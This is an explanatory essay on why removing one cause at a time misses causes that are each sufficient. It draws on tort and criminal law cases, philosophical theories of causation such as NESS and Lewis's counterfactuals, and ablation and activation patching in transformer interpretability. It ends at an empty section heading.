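# Why removing one cause at a time misses causes that are each sufficient, from legal cases to neural networks

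## The but-for test and its use on neural networks

Under the but-for test, an event C caused an event E only if E would not have happened without C. Lawyers use the test to decide who is responsible for a harm, philosophers have built theories of causation on it, and researchers apply it to neural networks when they switch off one part and check whether the output changes.

The but-for test gives the right answer for most ordinary events. Suppose a single lamp makes a room bright enough to read in at night. Without the lamp, the room would be too dark, so the test correctly identifies the lamp as a cause. Now suppose a second lamp of the same strength is also on. If either lamp were off, the other would still give enough light to read by, so neither passes the test. The test therefore implies that nothing lights the room, even though the two lamps are its only sources of light.

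The test is still hard to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and the law of torts (civil wrongs). People who explain events or assign blame want to know whether an act made a difference, and the test compares what happened with what would have happened without the act. It checks for counterfactual dependence, which means that changing C alone would have changed E. This is different from actual causation, which concerns what brought about a particular event, as opposed to what tends to bring about events of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains that the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the best known in this area, held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.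 The example of the two lamps shows why it cannot be necessary.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The two lamps are a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes act at once and each would have been enough for the effect. In preemption, one cause produces the effect and thereby stops another that would otherwise have produced it. The same room would be a case of preemption if lamp B were an emergency light that comes on only when lamp A goes out. In the diagram, an arrow means "makes bright" and a bar means "keeps off".

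```
Overdetermination:   lamp A ---> bright room <--- lamp B

Preemption:          lamp A ---> bright room <--- lamp B
                     lamp A ---| lamp B
```

Philosophers often illustrate preemption with a diagram of a few idealised neurons, in which one neuron triggers the effect and inhibits another that would otherwise have triggered it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) uses such a diagram and concludes from these cases that a cause need not be necessary for its effect.

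In both arrangements the room stays bright when someone switches off lamp A. With two ordinary lamps, a case of overdetermination, B was already giving enough light and continues to do so. With the emergency light, a case of preemption, B was off and comes on because A went off. The but-for test finds that neither lamp lit the room in either case. This is wrong about both lamps under overdetermination, but only about A under preemption.

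### Setting one variable by hand

Structural equations make this exact. A structural equation states how one variable depends on its immediate causes, and a set of them describes a whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the idea with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

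The knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the gas connection, the igniter and the meat are each 0 or 1. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on the grill, the equations give a gas level of 3, a flame of 3 and meat cooked to level 3 (well done).

An intervention sets one variable by hand. To find out what would have happened with a low flame, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1, leave the other equations alone and recompute. The gas level is still 3, and the meat comes out at 1 (rare). The intervention can affect only the variables that depend on Flame. We can't infer from the low flame that someone turned the knob down, because the intervention bypasses the knob, as if someone had poured kerosene into the grill and lit it with a match. To intervene on several variables, we replace the equation for each one.

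Let A and B each be 1 when their lamp is on, and let R be 1 when the room is bright enough to read in. In both arrangements, R = max(A, B), so one lamp is enough. The arrangements differ only in the equation for B. The encyclopedia uses the same equations for two children who throw rocks at a window.

| | Two ordinary lamps | Emergency light |
|---|---|---|
| Equation for B | B = 1 | B = 1 − A |
| What actually happens | A = 1, B = 1, R = 1 | A = 1, B = 0, R = 1 |
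| Set A to 0 | B = 1, R = 1 | B = 1, R = 1 |
| Set A to 0, hold B at its actual value | B = 1, R = 1 | B = 0, R = 0 |
| Set A and B to 0 | R = 0 | R = 0 |

The row in which only A changes is the but-for test, and it gives the same result for both rooms. The results differ if we also hold B at its actual value. This reveals lamp A's role when B is an emergency light, but not when B is an ordinary lamp, because the ordinary lamp is held on and keeps the room lit.

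### What a transformer is made of

Large language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the regular structure between a transformer's input and output. Each token starts as a list of numbers, its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The attention part consists of several heads that run in parallel, each carrying information from one token's position to another's. The MLP is a small network of simple units, or neurons, that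 processes the numbers at one position.

Each part of a layer takes its input from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its output to that total without overwriting what was there. At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. At the end, a fixed matrix converts it into logits. This design allows a lot of redundancy. Heads in different layers can each raise the score of the same token, because their outputs are added together. A later component can also respond to a change in an earlier one, since whatever the earlier one added stays in the stream unless some layer removes it.

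McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, wrote these steps out for a language model with 7 billion parameters. In words, their equations for one token position are:

- Attention output = a function of the previous layer's stream, at this position and all earlier ones
- MLP output = a function of the previous layer's stream at this position
- New stream = previous stream + attention output + MLP output
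- Logits = final stream, rescaled, × a fixed matrix

(In many other transformers, the MLP receives the stream after the attention output has been added.) The network's equations are structural equations in the same sense as the grill's. The input text corresponds to the settings of the knob and the igniter, and the numbers inside the network, called activations, correspond to the gas level and the flame. To intervene, a researcher overwrites an activation and lets the rest of the computation continue. The equations describe how the network's own components affect one another, and McGrath and colleagues add that they are not claiming that networks learn causal models of the world.

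The equations for the grill omit the oxygen they depend on, whereas a neural network's equations are complete. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore describes neural networks as complete causal graphs. A court has to guess what would have happened if the defendant had stayed at home, but a researcher can rerun the network without a given component and observe the result. So ignorance of the counterfactual doesn't explain why the but-for test can mislead researchers about a network. They know all of its billions of operations but lack a short account of which parts matter.

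### Ablation and activation patching

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can alter separately, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a feature that a second network has learned to identify in the activations. Researchers ablate a component by replacing its output to remove the information it carries. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resampled ablation with its output on another input.

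The choice of replacement matters because "without C" is undefined until we specify what replaces C. Zero has no special significance for most components. An average can be just as artificial. Mueller relays an example of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a point they never occupy. Resampling uses values that the component actually produces, but the result depends on which input they come from, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

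Whether a connection appears necessary can depend on the kind of ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes a tiny transformer with a known algorithm in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. The connection appears necessary under zero ablation, which destroys that information, but unnecessary when its value is resampled from a text with the same layout, because the position information is then identical. Both results are correct because the two ablations test different but-for claims.

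In activation patching, the researcher deliberately chooses what replaces a component's activation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the method with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one component, say the MLP in one layer, with its saved value. If the score for "Rome" falls and the score for "Paris" rises, that MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt mentions. The researcher then repeats the procedure for each of the other layers. A common measure of the effect is the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching components that handle English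 grammar or the idea of a location should have no effect. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead pick out the components that track language.

Patching from the altered prompt into the original is the same operation as resampled ablation. Researchers call it noising, and it tests whether a component is needed for the behaviour. Denoising patches from the original prompt into the altered one, to test whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour.

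### From effect sizes to circuits

Ablating a single component is therefore the but-for test with the component as C and the model's behaviour as E. Practitioners describe it in similar terms. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, lists noising as the default form of patching and as a measure of "necessity".

Ablation seems to differ from the but-for test in court because it yields a number rather than a yes or no. This should make it easier to detect causes that are each sufficient. If two lamps light a page and either is bright enough to read by, a light meter would register the loss of one even though a reader would not notice. Mueller concedes that causes in neural networks usually add up in this way, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of overdetermination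 in a large language model, though researchers had already documented preemption.

Researchers rarely keep the effect sizes to the end of the analysis, because they usually want a circuit, which is a subset of components and connections said to carry out a behaviour. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines finding a circuit as selecting a sparse subnetwork that is sufficient to recover the model's performance on a task. To turn effect sizes into a subset, researchers need a cut-off.

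*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, the best-known automatic method. ACDC works backwards from the output through the connections between components. At each connection, it substitutes the value from an altered input and computes how much further the model's output probabilities move from those of the intact model. If the increase is smaller than a threshold τ, it permanently deletes the connection. On prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses this rule, and notes that a higher τ gives a smaller circuit that matches the full model less closely.

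The two-lamp problem returns when a neuron has a threshold. Mueller describes two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off, so that either input alone takes it almost to its maximum. As an invented example, suppose the third neuron's output is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1) of −5 plus 10 for each active input. The output is almost exactly 1 with both inputs, 0.993 with one, and 0.007 with neither. Ablating either input alone lowers the output by 0.007, while ablating both lowers it by 0.993. A researcher who ablates one input at a time from the intact network, and discards any input whose effect is below 0.01, would discard both.

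ACDC would not make quite that mistake, because it tests each connection on a network from which it has already deleted others. It would delete whichever of the two connections it tested first, then keep the other because the circuit would not work without it. The resulting circuit works, and so meets the definition, but it omits one of the two connections that were driving the third neuron.

In cases of preemption, Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the preempting component and miss only its backup. That cannot be right if the backup makes up for the whole loss, as the emergency light does. It can be right if the backup makes up for only part of the loss. Whether ablation finds the preempting component then depends on how much of the loss remains and where the researcher has set τ.

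Suppose a researcher ablates one head and finds no change in the logit difference. The head may play no part in the behaviour. But the measurement would look the same if another head had been supplying the same information all along, if a later head had changed its output in response to the ablation, if the replacement value carried the same information as the original, or if the effect fell just under the threshold.

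## Two fires and one house: how the law handles sufficient causes

Courts had to deal with causes that are each sufficient long before researchers began ablating neural networks, because defendants can use such causes as an excuse. Someone whose fire burned down a house can point to a second fire that would have burned it down anyway. If the but-for test decides the case, this is a complete defence. If another person lit the second fire, that person has the same defence, and the owner of the house recovers nothing from either.

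American courts met this defence in lawsuits against railways, whose engines threw sparks onto dry land.

### Three railway fires

The earliest of the three best-known cases is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *Cook v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co.* (1898). One morning in May 1893, an engine started a fire at Boom Hill, where the railway had failed to clear combustible material from its land. The wind carried the fire towards a lumber camp a mile and a quarter to the northeast. Around midday the wind swung to the northwest, strengthened to a gale and drove a second fire, of unknown origin, towards the same camp. The two fires met before they reached the camp, and it burned.

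The jury awarded the owners half their loss. The trial judge awarded them all of it, about $54,000 after insurance, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court reversed and gave them nothing for the fire. The court took the verdict to mean that either fire alone would have destroyed the camp at the same time and to the same extent. It said that if two negligent people had set the fires, both would be liable for the whole loss, because each "in effect, adopts the conduct of his co-actor" and because nobody can divide the damage between them. But nobody was known to be responsible for the northwest fire, so the loss would have happened without anyone's negligence.

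This reasoning is inconsistent as an account of causation. The court corrected the trial judge for saying that neither fire was the cause of the loss, since it was more accurate to say that neither was the *sole* cause. Yet it then held that the northwest fire had "superseded" the railway's. On the facts the court had assumed, one could just as well say that the railway's fire superseded the other. The court treated the two fires differently because of who had lit them, but that had no effect on how the camp burned.

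The court had a better reason available. It strongly suspected that the jury was wrong and that the railway's fire had never reached the camp. If so, the northwest fire preempted the railway's, which was therefore not a cause.

The same railway relied on *Cook* in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, S.P. & S.S.M.R. Co.* (1920), which reached the Minnesota Supreme Court. Jacob Anderson claimed that an engine had set fire to a bog beside his land in August 1918, and that the bog smouldered until 12 October, when it flared up and burned his property. Great fires swept through northeastern Minnesota that day, with winds of up to 76 miles an hour. The trial judge refused to instruct the jury according to *Cook* and instead told them that if a greater fire had swept over the bog fire, the railway was liable only if the bog fire was still "a material or substantial factor" in the damage. The jury awarded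 Anderson $2,162.83.

The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the award. A state statute made railways liable for fires from their engines even if they had not been negligent, and the court held that it allowed no exception when the railway's fire merged with another of unknown origin. The court added that an earlier Minnesota decision led to the same result without the statute. Owners still had to show that the railway's fire had reached their land, alone or merged with others. The owners in the later *McCool v. Davis* lost because they could not show this.

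The Wisconsin Supreme Court returned to the question in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway Co.* (1927), on facts much like those of *Cook*. A fire from a locomotive merged with one of unknown origin 940 feet north of the plaintiff's property, and the court treated the two as equal in size. This time the railway was liable for the whole loss. The other fire was small and a day old, and no natural event could account for it, so the court was satisfied that some person had set it, although nobody knew who. If each wrongdoer could avoid liability by blaming the other, the court reasoned, the innocent owner would bear the loss. A railway could still defend itself by proving that the other fire had a natural origin, such as lightning, or was so much larger that it overwhelmed the railway's own.

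*Kingston* therefore narrowed *Cook* without overruling it, while the Minnesota court rejected the exception outright. In *In re M.S.* (1995), the California Supreme Court described a consensus that someone who negligently causes one of two merged fires is liable even if nobody's negligence caused the other.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing whether an act caused a harm with whether the person should pay for it. The legal scholars Wright and Puppe (2016) separate these questions in *Causation*. They list a "no worse off" limit on liability, which applies when a cause that nobody is responsible for would almost certainly have done the same harm anyway. The lightning exception makes sense as such a limit. It can't be a rule about causation, because a fire still burns a house when lightning starts another fire beside it.

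### The substantial factor test

The phrase the *Anderson* jury heard, "substantial factor," became a general test under which an act is a cause if it was a substantial factor in producing the harm. The American Law Institute (ALI), a body of lawyers that publishes summaries of American law called Restatements, used the phrase in its first two Restatements of Torts. The test gives the right answer for merged fires, since a fire big enough to burn a house by itself is plainly a substantial factor.

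However, the substantial-factor test gives no method for reaching that answer. A juror who can't tell whether the bog fire played a part in the damage learns from the test only that the part must be substantial. Most people settle the question by recognizing that the fire would have been enough by itself, which the test does not mention.

The federal government defended a similar test in *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a death from a mixture of drugs. It insisted that some contributions were too insubstantial to count, but could not say how substantial a cause had to be.

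### Wright's NESS test

The law professor Richard Wright offered a more exact repair. For Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, or NESS. Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, spell out the definition. C is a cause of E if there is a set N of conditions such that:

- every condition in N actually held, and C is one of them;
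- N is sufficient for E;
- N without C is not sufficient for E.

Wright and Puppe call a condition *strictly* necessary if the effect never occurs without it, *strongly* necessary if the effect would not have occurred without it on this occasion, and *weakly* necessary if it is needed to make some set of actual conditions sufficient for the effect. The but-for test requires strong necessity, while the NESS test requires only weak necessity. The two tests agree when there is no overdetermination or preemption, which is why the but-for test works for most events.

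The idea predates Wright. In 1843 John Stuart Mill argued that what people call "the cause" of an event is usually one of several conditions that were sufficient together. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré brought this idea into legal theory in their 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, and *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* calls their test largely identical to Wright's.

The version best known outside law is the philosopher John Mackie's INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. Mackie's example is a short circuit that sets a house on fire. The short circuit was not enough by itself, but it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough. The set was unnecessary because the house could have caught fire in other ways. The investigators in Mackie (1965) also establish that no other condition sufficient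 for the fire was present. Wright dropped that requirement, which the merged fires could not meet because each was sufficient to burn the house.

To apply NESS to the fires:

1. List what was actually there: the railway's fire, the other fire, the wind, dry fuel on the ground, and the house.
2. Pick out a set without the other fire: the railway's fire, the wind, the fuel and the house. That set is sufficient, because the railway's fire would have burned the house by itself.
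3. Take the railway's fire out of the set. Wind, fuel and a house do not make a fire, so the set needed it, and the railway's fire is a cause.
4. Do the same for the other fire, which is also a cause.

Under the but-for test, we remove the railway's fire but leave the other fire burning, so the house still burns and the railway's fire doesn't count as a cause. Under the NESS test, we remove the railway's fire from a set of conditions that was enough to burn the house without the other fire. The remaining conditions are no longer enough, so the railway's fire counts as a cause. It doesn't matter who lit either fire.

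The same procedure works when no single cause is sufficient. Fumerton and Kress mention five people who each put a drop of poison in a victim's coffee, when three drops are enough to kill. No single drop was necessary or sufficient for the death. But each drop belongs to a set of three that was enough to kill, and the other two drops in the set would not have been enough without it, so all five people are causes.

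The third part of the definition is meant to exclude irrelevant facts. If the railway's fire and its surroundings are sufficient, they are still sufficient when we add that a neighbour was wearing a blue shirt, but the set does not need that fact. Fumerton and Kress found a way to make the shirt count anyway. Let B be the fact that the neighbour wore the shirt, and let N be a sufficient set. The compound condition "either B is false or N holds" is true because N holds. It isn't sufficient for the fire, since it would also be true if B were false. But if we add B, N follows, so B becomes a necessary element of a sufficient set. They prevent this by barring compound conditions that have a sufficient condition as one of their parts.

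### The victim who is shot before the poison acts

Preemption cases are harder. Suppose Jones drinks tea containing a poison with no antidote, and someone shoots him dead before the poison takes effect. Jones would have died without the shot, so it fails the but-for test. The NESS test still counts it as a cause. Together with the facts that Jones was alive and that no surgeon was close enough to save him, the shot was sufficient for death, and those facts were not sufficient without it.

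But the poison also seems to pass the test. Jones had drunk a fatal dose, and there was no antidote. If those facts are sufficient for death, the poisoner also killed him, even though the poison never took effect.

Wright's answer, as Neyers (2004) summarised it in *Loss of a Chance et al*, is that the shot preempted the poison, so the poisoner was not a cause. The definition yields this result if we describe the poisoning in more detail. A poison kills through a series of steps that require the victim to be alive. "Jones was still alive when the poison took effect" therefore belongs in the set, and it was false, so the set containing the poison was never complete. The same would be true of a fire that reached a house that had already burned down.

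Fumerton and Kress object that Wright can get this result only by relying on the idea he set out to explain. A set of conditions is *lawfully* sufficient if, together with the laws of nature, it implies the effect. A fatal dose with no antidote implies that Jones will soon be dead, so the poisoner passes this test even if something else kills Jones first. The test also wrongly counts the length of a flagpole's shadow as a cause of the pole's height, because we can infer the height from the shadow and the angle of the sun. To exclude such cases, Wright has to require *causal* sufficiency, but then his definition of a cause contains the word "causal".

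Wright's *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (2001) bases NESS on causal sufficiency rather than merely analytical or empirical sufficiency. Wright and Puppe explain that a set of conditions is causally sufficient when the actual situation fulfils every condition in a causal law. People learn such laws from observation and experiment, for instance by changing one condition while holding the rest constant. We can therefore know how a poison kills before we know whether it killed Jones.

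I think this reply is good enough for a court, which only needs to know whether this poison killed this man. It won't satisfy a philosopher who wants an account of causation that takes no causal facts for granted. It also makes NESS depend on how much we know, since someone who knows that a poison is fatal, but not how quickly it acts, can't tell whether the set was complete. If the laws of nature give only probabilities, no set guarantees the effect, which is why Fumerton and Kress say that NESS presupposes a deterministic world.

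Circularity is less of a problem for researchers who study neural networks, because the network's equations already specify how each component affects the next. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) reports the computer scientist Judea Pearl's claim that causal models can make the intuition behind NESS precise where purely logical notions of sufficiency cannot. Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed this approach into their own definition of causation. The difficulty for neural network researchers is the number of possible sets, since twenty components have more than a million subsets, any of which might be sufficient.

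### Where the law stands

The ALI's Restatement (Third) of Torts dropped the substantial factor test. Section 26 keeps the but-for test as the ordinary standard. Section 27 makes an exception when each of several acts, without the others, would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time. Each act then counts as a factual cause. This applies even if the competing cause was innocent, so the railway in *Cook* would count as a cause of the loss.

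Criminal statutes can set a stricter test for causation. Joshua Banka died in 2010 after taking heroin bought from Marcus Burrage along with several other drugs. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of 20 years in prison for distributing heroin if death "results from" its use. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to his death, but neither could say whether Banka would have lived without it. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation.

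Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion illustrates this with baseball. If the first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be odd to say that the victory resulted from that home run. But no other single run was necessary in the 5–2 game either, so on this reasoning the victory resulted from none of the five. Under NESS all five runs are causes, because any three would have beaten the opponents' two. The Court was interpreting a criminal statute and noted the rule of lenity, under which ambiguities favour the defendant. That rule is a reason to read "results from" narrowly in the statute, but it has no bearing on causation outside the law.

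The Court did not decide what should happen if a drug would have been fatal by itself, as when two dealers each sell the same person a fatal dose. It acknowledged that someone who fatally stabs a victim just as another person fatally shoots him is generally liable for homicide. It declined to accept or reject that rule because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. SCOTUSblog's *Burrage v. United States* accordingly describes the holding as limited to drugs that are not independently sufficient causes.

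The Supreme Court has kept to the but-for test in later cases about other statutes, such as the employment discrimination case *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020).

The UK Supreme Court departed from the but-for test in *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch* (2021), a case about insurance for business losses caused by nearby outbreaks of disease. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed its COVID-19 restrictions even without the local cases. The court held that each case of the disease was an equally effective cause of the restrictions. It compared the cases to twenty people who push a bus off a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough.

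## Two rocks and a bottle: Lewis's theory and its counterexamples

The NESS test identifies causes using sets of conditions that were enough for the effect, which makes it hard to exclude a poisoner whose victim someone else shot first. Lewis saw the same problem in older theories that defined a cause as part of a minimal sufficient set. In *Causation* (1973), he wrote that "the prospects look dark" for such theories and built his own on the but-for test instead. The but-for test easily excludes the poisoner, but it also excludes the shooter, because the death depended on neither the poison nor the shot.

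### Chains of dependence

Lewis's theory concerns particular events, such as a kiss or a death, under deterministic laws. It rests on three definitions:

- If c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e *causally depends* on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c.
- A *causal chain* is a finite sequence of actual events c, d, e, … in which d causally depends on c, e on d, and so on.
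- c is a *cause* of e if and only if a causal chain leads from c to e.

Dependence is the but-for test, applied only to distinct events. Without that limit, saying "hello" would be a cause of saying "hello" loudly. A chain of dependence can have a single link, so any event that passes this test is a cause. Lewis allows longer chains so that the theory can also include causes that fail the test.

To say what would have happened without c, Lewis compares possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world where both are true resembles the actual world more than any world where A is true and C is false. It also holds trivially if A is impossible. The most similar world normally shares our history until just before the event in question, when a small breach of the laws of nature makes it diverge. On Lewis's account, if a barometer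 had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong. Lewis forbids backtracking, which is reasoning from a changed event back to changed causes. An intervention on the gas grill also avoids backtracking, since it lowers the flame without changing the knob.

### Three ways to break a bottle

The standard test cases involve Suzy and Billy, two expert rock-throwers who appear in Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004). Either can break a bottle with one throw.

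Suppose first that Billy will throw only if Suzy doesn't. Suzy throws, Billy sees this and puts his rock down, and her rock breaks the bottle. In this case, called early preemption, the breaking doesn't depend on Suzy's throw, because Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But her rock would not have been halfway to the bottle without her throw. If it had vanished at that point, the bottle would have survived, because Billy had already put his rock down. These two dependences form a chain from Suzy's throw to the breaking, and no such chain starts from Billy's readiness to throw.

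The ban on backtracking is essential here. Without it, one could argue that if the rock had not been in the air, Suzy must not have thrown it, so Billy would have thrown his. In *Postscripts to "Causation"* (1986), Lewis explains that the middle event must also come neither too early nor too late. A point before Billy noticed Suzy's throw is too early, because if her rock had vanished then, he would still have thrown his.

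In late preemption, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, Suzy a split second before Billy. Her rock breaks the bottle, and his flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Her rock's flight depends on her throw, but the breaking doesn't depend on her rock's flight, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway. This is true at every point of the flight, since only the breaking itself stops Billy's rock from hitting the bottle. No chain of dependence connects Suzy's throw to the breaking, so Lewis's theory implies that her throw did not cause it, which is plainly wrong.

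Finally, suppose the rocks strike together, each hard enough to shatter the bottle. The chains from Suzy's throw and Billy's throw both break at the same link as before.

| | Billy holds back | Suzy's rock arrives first | The rocks strike together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's rock in flight depends on her throw | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The breaking depends on Suzy's rock in flight | Yes | No | No |
| Suzy's throw is a cause, on the 1973 theory | Yes | No | No |
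| Billy's throw, or readiness to throw, is a cause, on the 1973 theory | No | No | No |

### When the rocks strike together

Lewis put simultaneous cases aside in a 1973 footnote, calling them "useless as test cases because I lack firm naive opinions about them". Hitchcock (2007) notes that many authors, though not Lewis, treat overdetermination as a counterexample to the claim that causation requires dependence. Courts also need an answer, because when two fires burn down a house, they have to decide who must pay the owner.

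By 1986 Lewis had changed his mind about many of these cases. The philosopher Martin Bunzl had pointed out that in realistic examples the two causes usually produce an intermediate event together. Suppose the two rocks jolt the bottle harder than either would have alone. That jolt depends on each throw, and the breaking depends on the jolt, so a chain of dependence leads from each throw to the breaking.

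This solution assumes, as Lewis makes explicit, that without the hard jolt there would have been no jolt at all. If a single rock's weaker jolt had replaced it, the bottle would still have broken and the chain of dependence would fail. Lewis denied that a barely different event would replace a missing one. Ablating a neuron involves a similar choice. Setting it to zero corresponds to no jolt, while setting it to the value it would have had with one active input corresponds to the weaker jolt.

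Some cases may have no such middle event. Lewis left these as "spoils to the victor", meaning that we should accept the answer from whichever theory does best on clearer cases. He thought cases with no middle event required perfectly sharp thresholds, which the actual laws of nature don't provide.

Lewis also proposed that the cause could be a larger event made up of both throws. Removing that event removes both throws, which saves the bottle. This avoids the absurd result that nothing broke the bottle, even if neither throw is a cause by itself, but it doesn't settle whether Suzy helped to break it. Removing a still larger event, made up of the two throws and a dog's bark, would also save the bottle. To exclude the bark, we have to require that no smaller part of the combination would pass the test.

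### Fragile events and borrowed dependence

One way to handle late preemption is to be stricter about what counts as the same event. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have broken slightly later. If that later breaking would have been a different event, then the actual breaking did depend on her throw. Lewis calls an event *fragile* if a small change in when or how it happened would have made it a different event.

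Treating events as fragile gives them too many causes. In one of Lewis's examples, Boddie eats a big dinner and then some poisoned chocolates. The dinner slows the poison, which slightly changes the time and manner of his death. If the death is fragile enough, the dinner is one of its causes. In another example, eight members of a firing squad shoot a man while a ninth holds his fire. A ninth bullet would have made a minute difference to the death, so if the death is fragile enough, the ninth soldier caused it by not shooting. Even Billy's late throw would count as a cause of the bottle shattering, because his rock's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's.

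We would need a strict standard for Suzy's throw and a lenient one for Boddie's dinner. Lewis called the task of explaining such a double standard "not so much unfinished as unbegun". Researchers face a similar choice about how strict to be when they set ACDC's threshold for keeping a connection in a circuit.

In 1986 Lewis preferred another repair, which he called *quasi-dependence*. If Suzy made an identical throw on a day when Billy was at home, the breaking would depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the bottle is the same on both days, and Lewis found it hard to believe that it could be causal on only one of them. An effect quasi-depends on an event if processes just like the one between them, under the same laws, show dependence in the great majority of surroundings. Each link in a causal chain may then be either dependence or quasi-dependence.

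This gives the right answer when Billy's rock arrives late. Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not, because no process runs from his throw to the breaking. If the rocks strike together, both throws are causes, as they are under NESS. (Later theories based on structural equations get Suzy's throw right by holding fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit.) Hall points out that "just like" needs a standard for how close a match must be, because the gravity of Billy's rock makes the flight of Suzy's rock slightly different from what it would be without his.

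### Trumping and influence

Quasi-dependence fails if nothing interrupts the backup cause. Jonathan Schaffer's *Trumping Preemption* (2000) describes a world where, by a law of magic, the first spell cast each day takes effect at midnight. Merlin casts a spell at noon to turn a prince into a frog. Morgana casts the same spell at six, and at midnight the prince becomes a frog. Merlin's spell is the cause, because it came first.

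In *Causation As Influence* (2000), Lewis admitted he used to think all preemption was "cutting", in which something stops the backup process before it reaches the effect. But nothing seems to cut off Morgana's spell. The events after it could be exactly the same as on a day when Merlin cast no spell, and on that day the frog would have depended on her spell. The frog therefore quasi-depends on Morgana's spell, and the theory wrongly counts her spell as a cause.

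Lewis responded with a new theory that considers what would happen if an event were changed slightly, as well as if it were removed. An *alteration* of an event is a version of it that occurs at a slightly different time or in a slightly different manner. Event c *influences* event e if and only if c has a substantial range of alterations c₁, c₂, … that are not too different from c, e has alterations e₁, e₂, … that are not all the same, and e₁ would have occurred if c₁ had, e₂ if c₂ had, and so on. The range for c includes what actually happened. Event c causes e if a chain of influence leads from c to e.

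The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Lewis's example of a major and a sergeant who both shout "Advance!" The soldiers obey the major, who has the higher rank. If the major had shouted a different order, they would have acted differently, but changing the sergeant's order would have had no effect. Similarly, if Suzy had thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have broken sooner, while small changes to Billy's late throw make no difference.

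However, a large enough change to Billy's throw would also change when the bottle broke. If he had thrown well before Suzy, it would have broken earlier. Lewis has to exclude that change as too distant, but he has no measure of distance that excludes it and still allows similar changes to Suzy's throw. The theory also makes Boddie's dinner a cause of his death again, since the dinner influences when and how he dies. In Jonathan Bennett's example, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but most people would say that it caused only the delay.

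The influence account can also miss a cause. Hall reports a case from the philosopher Stephen Yablo in which Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and Billy throws a Smart Rock, which carries a computer and its own propulsion. The Smart Rock will make sure that the bottle breaks at exactly the time and in exactly the way that it does. Suzy's throw happens to be perfect, so the Smart Rock never intervenes, but it would have corrected for any difference in her throw. Her rock breaks the bottle, yet no change to her throw would change the breaking. Treating events as fragile doesn't help either, because the bottle would still break at the same time and in the same way without her throw. A neural network that fully repaired itself would present the same problem, because varying a component would reveal no more than ablating it.

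Some philosophers doubt that trumping is a kind of preemption. Bernstein, in *A Closer Look at Trumping*, argues that the supposed examples are early preemption or overdetermination. Hitchcock (2011), in *Trumping and contrastive causation*, also sees little reason to call trumping preemption.

*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) shows why the dispute is hard to settle from behaviour alone. It models a private who charges when a general and a major both order it. In one model, either order triggers the charge directly, and both orders count as causes. In the other, the general's order blocks an intermediate step that would have made the major's order effective, so only the general's order counts. Both models predict the same behaviour for every combination of orders to charge, so we have to know what happens between the orders and the charge to decide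 between them.

### The boulder and the hiker

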